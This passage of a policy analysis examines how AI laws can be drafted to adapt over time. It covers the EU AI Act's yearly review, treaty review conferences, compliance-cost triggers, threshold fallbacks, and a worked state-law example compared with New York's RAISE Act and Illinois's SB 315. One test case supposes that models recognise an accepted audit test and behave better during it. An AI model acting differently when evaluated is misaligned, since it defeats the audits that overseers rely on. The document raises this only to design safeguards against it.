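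Agencies can also weaken a hammer that depends on their own procedures. Under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, factories had to apply for individual limits on toxic emissions if the EPA was more than 18 months late with a national standard. Shortly before that date arrived in 2002, the agency rewrote its regulations so that the first application was little more than a notice, and the full one was due up to two years later. A hammer is harder for an agency to weaken if the statute itself contains the rule that will apply.

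### The EU's yearly review

Under the EU AI Act's review provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess once a year whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must consider whether the high-risk list needs whole new areas, and by August 2029 it must evaluate the Act as a whole. It must propose amendments "if necessary".

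The first yearly assessment was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that date (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and delivered its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. For this report, officials consulted national governments, collected 547 responses from companies, campaigners and the public, and sorted 3,791 AI incidents that an international database had recorded from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% needed a closer look.

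The officials identified one potential gap in the bans, for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They marked other concerns for monitoring, including mental-health chatbots, debt collection, scams and political deepfakes. The Commission has no deadline for deciding on any of these. The database is weak evidence for some of them because it draws mostly on media reports, and journalists notice a fake video of a politician far more often than a tenant whom a screening system wrongly rejected.

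The most recent incidents in the evidence were also almost a year old when the report came out, and AI time horizons grow about ten-fold in a year at the rate METR currently estimates.

Lawmakers were already dealing with the one gap. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained no ban on such images, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council added one in March 2026, and Parliament included its own version at about the same time. Parliament adopted the whole amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records.

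The digital rights network EDRi objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the ban and should have used the process in Article 112. But that process produces only a report, and extending the bans still takes new legislation. If lawmakers had waited for the report, they would have started in late May. The unfinished review may still have helped, since by March the Commission had told a member of Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

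Most of the governments the Commission consulted saw no need to change either list, mainly because they had little or no experience of the rules. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027, so the 2026 and 2027 assessments will also come before any company has had to follow them. A drafter can avoid such empty reviews by counting the review interval from the day the duties begin and, until then, asking only whether new dangers have appeared.

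Nobody lost anything when the Commission was nine months late. EU governments can sue it for failing to act, and Sweden did so successfully over scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. The criteria were due in December 2013, the court ruled in December 2015, and the first set did not become law until 2017. Few governments would go to that trouble over a report that doesn't require the Commission to act.

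### Conferences that may decide nothing

International agreements often rely on review conferences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty's members would hold a review conference every three years. Only an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, could amend the treaty, and it would have to do so by consensus.

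The closest model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members have met about every five years since 1975 but have never amended it. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The 1995 conference did produce a binding decision, to extend the treaty indefinitely, because the treaty required it to choose between that and a fixed-term extension. A drafter could likewise list the questions, such as the two training thresholds, on which a conference must vote.

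Scher and colleagues accept that the three-year interval may need to be shorter because AI changes quickly. Their draft relies more on two other clauses. Under one, a technical body would test new models to learn whether the thresholds still made sense. Under the other, its director-general could change a threshold at once if waiting would endanger security, but the change would last only 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

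The default after 30 days favours whichever government prefers the old threshold. Suppose the tests showed that a model trained with 10²³ operations was dangerous, and a Chinese or American company was about to sell one. Its government could restore the old threshold by withholding consent. The draft could instead keep the emergency threshold in force until both governments agreed to cancel it. That would be safer, but it would give an international official a power that neither government is likely to accept. A compromise would be to let an emergency change last six months, long enough for each government to repeat the tests.

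### Duties that wait until compliance is cheap

These reviews all help decide whether an existing rule should change. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes a measurement that determines when a new rule takes effect. AI systems should soon be able to do much of the work that AI laws require, such as testing models, writing reports and watching for incidents. A legislature worried about regulating too early could pass a law now that takes effect only once AI can do most of this work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an "automatability trigger". They generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, which makes their agreement on this device more interesting.

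Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model gives that help currently takes expensive human experts. The law would therefore take effect one month after the commerce secretary determined that an automated test existed that:

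- could tell whether a model was covered, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- was available to every covered firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that people could easily check.

A trigger like this caps costs for small firms as well as large ones, while a computation threshold exempts only the small ones. It also gives software companies a reason to build the test, since a market will open when it works. O'Keefe and Frazier admit two main weaknesses: dangerous models might appear before the test is ready, and the cost savings would be hard to measure. They add that someone trying to build a dangerous model could use the test to check their progress.

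The accuracy requirement is hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to run it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Nobody has 300 models that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and creating them would be dangerous. The secretary would have to accept weaker evidence, such as tests on models with harmless stand-in skills, and a company that wanted to delay the law could challenge that decision in court.

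The clause also sets no deadline for a determination, so the secretary never has to consider the question. Developers know the most about testing their own models, but they would benefit if no test existed. A company that owned the only good test could keep the law from taking effect by charging more than $10,000 for it.

The EU came close to a similar arrangement when the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of technical standards, with a final date in case they were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by then. Without the final date, the start of the law would have depended on committees in which industry engineers do much of the work. With it, the worst case was a delay that lawmakers had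 already accepted. O'Keefe and Frazier's clause needs the same addition:

> This Act takes effect one month after the Secretary makes that determination, or on 1 January 2030, whichever is earlier. Until then, the Secretary shall publish a decision every six months on whether such a test exists.

The fixed date brings back some of the risk of regulating too early. How far away to set it depends on whether the legislature is more worried about acting too early or too late.

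### A weak clause and a strong one

The weak clause below resembles many that legislatures have passed:

> Every three years, the Under Secretary shall review the threshold in section 2(12) and report to Congress on any changes that the Under Secretary considers appropriate.

It names someone to act and a date, but nothing else. The Under Secretary can choose the evidence, report that more monitoring is needed, and leave the number alone. The strong clause assumes that the statute already lets the Under Secretary move the threshold up or down within fixed limits:

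> (a) By 1 March each year, the Under Secretary shall publish a decision to keep, raise or lower the threshold in section 2(12). The decision must give reasons and list the models below the threshold that the Center tested in the past year, with the results.
>
> (b) If the Center, a licensed auditor or a State attorney general submits evidence that a model trained below the threshold presents catastrophic risk, the Under Secretary shall publish a further decision within 90 days.
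>
> (c) If the Under Secretary misses a deadline in this section, the threshold falls 30 days later to one third of its previous level, but not below 10²⁵ operations, and stays there until the Under Secretary publishes the decision.

In the earlier example, the computation needed to train a dangerous model halves every eight months and drops below the 10²⁶ threshold after 16 months. Under the weak clause, the first review is due after 36 months, when the model needs only 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Even then, the report might recommend nothing.

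Suppose the law includes the strong clause and passes on 1 March. The first yearly decision keeps the threshold, which is reasonable because the model still needs 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. In month 18 the Center finds a dangerous model below the threshold and submits its results. The Under Secretary should decide by month 21. Without a decision, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in month 22. The model then needs 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the law covers it again after a six-month gap.

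The default in the strong clause copies the hammer provision in hazardous-waste law. Developers would press the agency to decide on time to avoid a threshold two-thirds lower. Because Congress has written the fallback number into the statute, it applies without anyone having to prove an injury in court. The yearly list of tests also makes it harder for the agency to keep the current threshold with boilerplate, because a court reviewing the decision could compare the agency's reasons with the test results.

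The clause could itself be abused. An Under Secretary who wanted a lower threshold could miss the deadline on purpose and get one without giving reasons. The 10²⁵ floor limits how far the threshold can fall, and a rule that the fallback can apply only once in any two years would limit how often. An Under Secretary who wanted no change could stop the Center from testing models below the threshold, which would leave the yearly list empty. The statute should therefore set a minimum number of tests and let the Center choose the models.

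## A worked example: planning how a frontier AI law will change

Clauses that work well alone can conflict when combined in one law. A two-thirds rule protects an audit duty from repeal but does not stop it from expiring on its end date. A drafter can find such conflicts by writing out the whole plan, putting it on a calendar and working through what happens when something goes wrong.

### The invented state

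The example is a state law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, revenue test and reporting deadline.

The speed of a correction depends on the state's political calendar, so the example needs some assumptions about it:

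- The legislature meets from January to April each year. Its bills need a simple majority and take effect on 1 June.
- Voters can pass laws, and can set the majority that the legislature needs to amend them, as in California. They passed this law in November 2026. Ballot measures go to the voters only in November of even years, and take effect the following 1 January.
- The state elects a governor and a legislature in November 2028.

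In a state without such ballot measures, a later simple majority could probably ignore every two-thirds rule in the plan.

| Provision | How it changes | Date | If nobody acts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Two-thirds vote at first, then ordinary vote | Protection ends 1 January 2032 | They stay | In *Amwest*, a court struck down an exemption that did not further the law's purposes |
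| Incident duty | Ordinary vote to strengthen, two-thirds to weaken | Protection ends 1 January 2032 | The duty continues | Congress made most expiring Patriot Act powers permanent a year before audits found misuse of related powers |
| Audit duty | As for incidents, but it needs an ordinary vote to renew it | Starts 1 January 2028, expires 30 June 2031 | It winds down over 12 months | Outside checks under Sarbanes-Oxley cost far more than regulators had predicted |
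| Coverage threshold | Regulator moves it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | Decision by 1 March each year, and within 90 days of new evidence | It falls to a third of its level 30 days later, but not below 10²⁵ | The computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months |
| Technical standards | Regulator keeps a list of accepted audit methods | Decision within 60 days of a challenge | The challenged method leaves the list | METR's January 2026 tasks were too easy for the strongest models by May |
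| Regulator | Ordinary vote to add duties, two-thirds to close it | Protection ends 1 January 2032 | It continues | New York's AI office took almost six months to make its first full-time hire |
| Penalties | Ordinary vote to raise them, two-thirds to lower them | Inflation adjustment every 1 January | They rise with prices | Congress disabled the duty to buy health insurance by cutting its penalty to zero |

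The framework duty follows the same rules as the incident duty. Only the audit duty has an end date, because it costs the most and nobody has much experience with it. A simple majority can therefore end audits in 2031 by letting the duty expire, although repealing it in 2030 would take a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds rule is meant to protect the duty until there is evidence about it, and the end date is meant to make legislators look at that evidence.

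The wind-down lasts 12 months because this legislature adjourns in April, and a six-month wind-down would end before the next session began. Six months might be enough for Congress, which sits for most of the year. The expiry date falls after 1 June, when ordinary bills take effect, so a renewal can take effect in time without the special majority that Utah's needed in 2025.

The regulator has no end date because replacing its staff would be slow. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment in late September, about six months after the governor signed the law creating the office on 27 March. Developers pay for the regulator through fees, as Lazarus had wanted for climate regulators. New York and Illinois both charge large developers the cost of running their laws, but their legislatures still have to appropriate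 the money, so a hostile majority could restrict either office's funding.

### The calendar

The state is invented, so none of these dates is a real deadline. "Plan" marks a date the drafter chose, "assumed" marks an event made up to test the plan, and "result" marks a date that follows from the other two.

| Date | What happens | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, except for audits | Plan |
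| 1 November 2027 | Case 1: the regulator receives evidence of a dangerous model below the threshold | Assumed |
| 1 January 2028 | Audits begin | Plan |
| 29 February 2028 | Case 1: a lower threshold takes effect | Result |
| 1 March 2028, then yearly | The regulator publishes its threshold decision | Plan |
| 1 September 2028 | Case 4: an auditor shows that a method no longer works | Assumed |
| January 2029 | Case 2: a government that opposes the law takes office | Assumed |
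| 29 January 2029 | Case 4: the last outdated audit results are replaced | Result |
| 30 June 2030 | The state auditor's evaluation of the audit duty is due | Plan |
| Spring 2031 | Case 3: the legislature goes home without a renewal vote | Assumed |
| 30 June 2031 | The audit duty expires and the wind-down begins | Plan |
| 1 January 2032 | The two-thirds rules end | Plan |
| 1 June 2032 | Case 2: earliest repeal by simple majority. Case 3: a late renewal takes effect | Result |
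| 30 June 2032 | The wind-down ends | Plan |

The evaluation would cover two and a half years of audits and arrive six months before the 2031 session, which falls in a year without a state election. The cases below are separate tests, so the government in case 2 does not cause the missed vote in case 3.

### Four cases under the plan

**A dangerous model below the threshold.** Ten months after the law takes effect, a licensed auditor finds that a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations can give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, and sends the results to the regulator on 1 November 2027. The regulator has 90 days, until 30 January 2028, to decide whether to lower the threshold. If it does, the change takes effect after 30 days' notice, so the law covers the model by 29 February. If the regulator ignores the evidence, the threshold automatically falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ on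 the same day, so in either case the law covers the model within four months of the auditor's report.

This works less well if the model needed only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, because the automatic fall in the threshold would not reach it and the regulator would have to act. The four months also start only when the evidence arrives, so if nobody tests the model until the following summer, the change will come that much later. Lowering the threshold only brings the developer under the duties, and if the developer published the model's weights in November, other people will still have them in February. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a framework or an audit, because the regulator can't change the revenue test.

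**A new government wants to repeal the law.** A governor and a legislature with 55% of the seats in each chamber take office in January 2029 after campaigning against the law. They can't repeal the protected duties by themselves until the two-thirds rules end on 1 January 2032. A repeal passed in that year's session would take effect on 1 June 2032, 41 months after they took office. They could instead put a repeal to the voters in November 2030, and if it passed, the law would end on 1 January 2031.

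They could also weaken the law without a vote. A new head of the regulator could decide on 1 March 2029 to raise the threshold to 10²⁷. After 180 days' notice, the higher threshold would apply from 28 August 2029 and might exempt all but the largest few developers. A court could review the decision, but this is still the weakest point of the plan. A drafter who worries more about this than about outdated numbers could lower the ceiling.

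Whether 41 months is too long depends on whether the government is right about the law. An ordinary statute would be gone by 1 June 2029, three years sooner. Those three extra years cost companies money if the law is a waste, but they protect the public if the law is preventing disasters.

**The legislature misses a renewal vote.** A budget dispute takes up the 2031 session, and the legislature does not vote on renewing the audit duty. Developers that already had to hire auditors must continue for another year, but a company that first qualifies in August 2031 does not have to hire one. If the legislature renews the duty in the 2032 session, the renewal takes effect on 1 June, 11 months after the expiry date and before the wind-down ends. If it misses that vote too, the duty ends on 30 June 2032. The incident and framework duties continue throughout.

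**An audit method becomes obsolete.** On 1 September 2028 an auditor shows that models now recognise one of the tests on the list of accepted audit methods and behave better during it. The regulator has until 31 October to replace or defend the method. If it does neither, the method comes off the list, and auditors then use another listed method or, if none is left, justify their own.

This doesn't fix the audits that companies have already passed using the old method, and those could otherwise stand for most of a year. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, auditors might have had to file supplemental reports when new information cast doubt on an earlier finding, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The plan copies that idea and gives companies 90 days to repeat the affected tests. The last old result is out of use by 29 January 2029, five months after the challenge.

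### The same cases under two simpler laws

The fixed law has the same duties, but the threshold and the audit method are in its text. It has no end date, and changing any of it takes two-thirds of each chamber. The expiring law also has everything in its text, and a simple majority can amend it, but all of it ends on 31 December 2029. The table gives the earliest date on which the fault would be corrected under each law, and the delay.

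| Case | The plan | Fixed law | Expiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous model, 1 November 2027 | 29 February 2028 (4 months) | 1 June 2028 (7 months), with two-thirds | 1 June 2028 (7 months) |
| 2. New government, January 2029 | 1 June 2032 (41 months), or 1 January 2031 (24 months) with the voters | No date, or 1 January 2031 (24 months) with the voters | 1 June 2029 (5 months) |
| 3. Missed renewal vote | 1 June 2032 (11 months), gap for new developers only | No vote needed | 1 June 2030 (5 months), gap in every duty |
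| 4. Obsolete method, 1 September 2028 | 29 January 2029 (5 months) | 1 June 2029 (9 months), with two-thirds | 1 June 2029 (9 months) |

Each law does best in at least one case. The fixed law can't lapse, and the expiring law lets a new majority get what it wants soonest. The plan leads by only three months in the first case, because a state legislature that meets every year and has no filibuster can correct a number quickly if it wants to.

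The difference is larger once we account for the chance that the bill fails. Suppose a bill to lower the threshold has a chance p of passing in each session. The first possible correction comes after seven months, and each failed session adds 12, so the average wait is 7 + 12 × (1 − p)/p months. If a simple majority passes the bill half the time, the average is 19 months. If the two-thirds rule cuts the chance to 20%, the average is 55 months, nearly five years. Both percentages are invented, but developers newly covered by the law would lobby against the bill.

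The wait is shorter than 19 months under the expiring law, because its renewal bill gives legislators a second opportunity to fix the number. If the correction has an even chance of passing in 2028 and otherwise goes into a successful renewal in 2029, the average wait is 13 months. But the expiring law is the only one of the three whose requirements can all lapse by accident. A five-month gap is shorter than the plan's 11 months, but no developer has to report an incident during it. If the 2030 session also fails to pass a renewal, the law is gone.

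### New York's RAISE Act

The drafter of the invented law could think only about how it would change. The same questions apply to two real laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Question | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| How can the legislature change it? | Ordinary bill | Ordinary bill |
| Does anything expire? | No | No |
| Who may update the definitions and the 10²⁶ threshold? | Legislature only | Legislature only |
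| Who may add duties? | The AI office, for reporting and publication | Legislature only |
| Who chooses the audit methods? | No audit duty | The auditor |
| When is the first report on changing the law due? | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| What if nobody acts on that report? | The law stays as it is | The law stays as it is |
| What if an equivalent federal law arrives? | It can stand in for the incident duty | It can stand in for the whole Act |

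New York's legislature has already shown how easily it can change the Act. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the entire first version and replaced it with a new text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legislator introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, 18 days after the governor signed the original, and the governor signed the new text on 27 March, 80 days after its introduction.

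Future corrections will probably be slower, because this one was agreed before the legislature passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors often sign a bill in return for agreed changes, which the legislature then passes separately. Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The compromise version puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

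New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) gives the new AI office narrower authority than Davis Wright Tremaine suggests by calling it broad. The office may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It could probably define a phrase that the Act leaves open, such as "substantially modified". The section doesn't mention the definitions that the Act settles, so the office almost certainly can't change the 10²⁶ threshold.

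New York's courts are also strict about agencies that make large policy choices. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) the state's highest court struck down a health council's limits on indoor smoking, largely because weighing health against business costs was the legislature's job. In 2014 it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. Spangler reports that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. Such a requirement involves neither reporting nor publication, so it would probably take a new law. That law might be hard to pass, since CSIS found that the idea no longer appeared in the newer state bills after SB 1047.

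A pending bill would strengthen the Act in a different way, by making the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks (Legilist, *S 10456*, 2026). The present Act requires a large developer to describe how it handles risks and to follow its own framework, but sets no minimum level of safety. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the rewrite, proposed the bill in May 2026, seven weeks after the governor signed the rewrite. It was still in committee at its last recorded action.

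In the first test case, New York would be close to the invented state. Starting on 1 January 2028, two months after the dangerous model appears, its office must report to the governor and legislative leaders and include any updates it recommends. If the legislature then moved as fast as it did in 2026, a lower threshold could be law by the end of March. But legislators don't have to act on the report. The office has also only recently started hiring, although it has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

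A new majority could repeal the Act in its first session, as it could any other New York statute, and the Act needs no renewal vote to stay in force. The problem of an obsolete audit method doesn't arise because the Act requires no audits. Developers need only disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. An early version of the bill did require audits, but CSIS reports that the requirement was removed after fierce opposition.

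### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois copied most of this text and added the audits. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* records that a floor amendment replaced the whole bill before the Senate passed it on 21 May 2026, and that the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May. Under the state constitution, a bill passed after 31 May can't take effect until 1 June of the next year unless three-fifths of the members of each house vote for an earlier date. A legislature that learned of a fault in the summer could still pass a fix in its autumn session, but with only a simple majority the fix couldn't take effect until the following June.

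The review also comes late. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the state's emergency management agency to recommend updates every year, but only from 1 January 2029, which is 14 months after the dangerous model appears in the first test case. The legislature could correct the threshold in spring 2028 without the report, but no one would be responsible for recommending it. Illinois also gives the agency no general power to write rules, so it couldn't add even the reporting duties that New York's office could. Chicago couldn't pass its own rules either, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

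Illinois deals better with the obsolete audit method. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" rather than a named test, so methods can improve without an amendment. But nobody has to declare a method obsolete. The state doesn't license auditors, and the developer chooses its own. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the Act, including by following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, so a company could follow a framework full of outdated safety tests and still pass.

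### What happens if Congress acts

Both laws let developers meet some or all state requirements by following federal ones. New York's office may designate a federal rule on incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, but it must send New York a copy of each report and meet the state's other requirements. In Illinois, following a designated federal law counts as complying with the whole Act. To qualify, the federal law must also address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require comparable outside audits.

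The June draft in Congress would probably have failed both tests. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, while both states give 72 hours.

A developer that opts into the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks state law, so the state attorney general can sue even if federal officials do nothing. If Congress later weakens the rule, New York's office must withdraw the designation and the Illinois agency must update its guidance. Neither has a deadline, but a drafter could add one of 60 days, after which the state duty would return automatically.

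None of this helps if Congress pre-empts the state laws. New York's Act has a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down part of it, and a general Illinois statute does much the same for SB 315. If the pre-emption later ended, both Acts would take effect again with their old thresholds and with fines still capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, because neither Act adjusts the fines for inflation.

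New York could close most of the distance to the plan with one addition to the section on rulemaking:

> The office may by regulation raise or lower the number in section 1420(9)(a), but not below 10²⁵ or above 10²⁷ operations. The office shall publish a decision on that number, with reasons, by 1 March each year.

Illinois would need more, since its agency has no rulemaking power to extend. The easiest improvement would be to bring the first report forward from January 2029 to January 2028, so that legislators have its recommendations in time for the spring session and five months to pass a correction before the 31 May cutoff.
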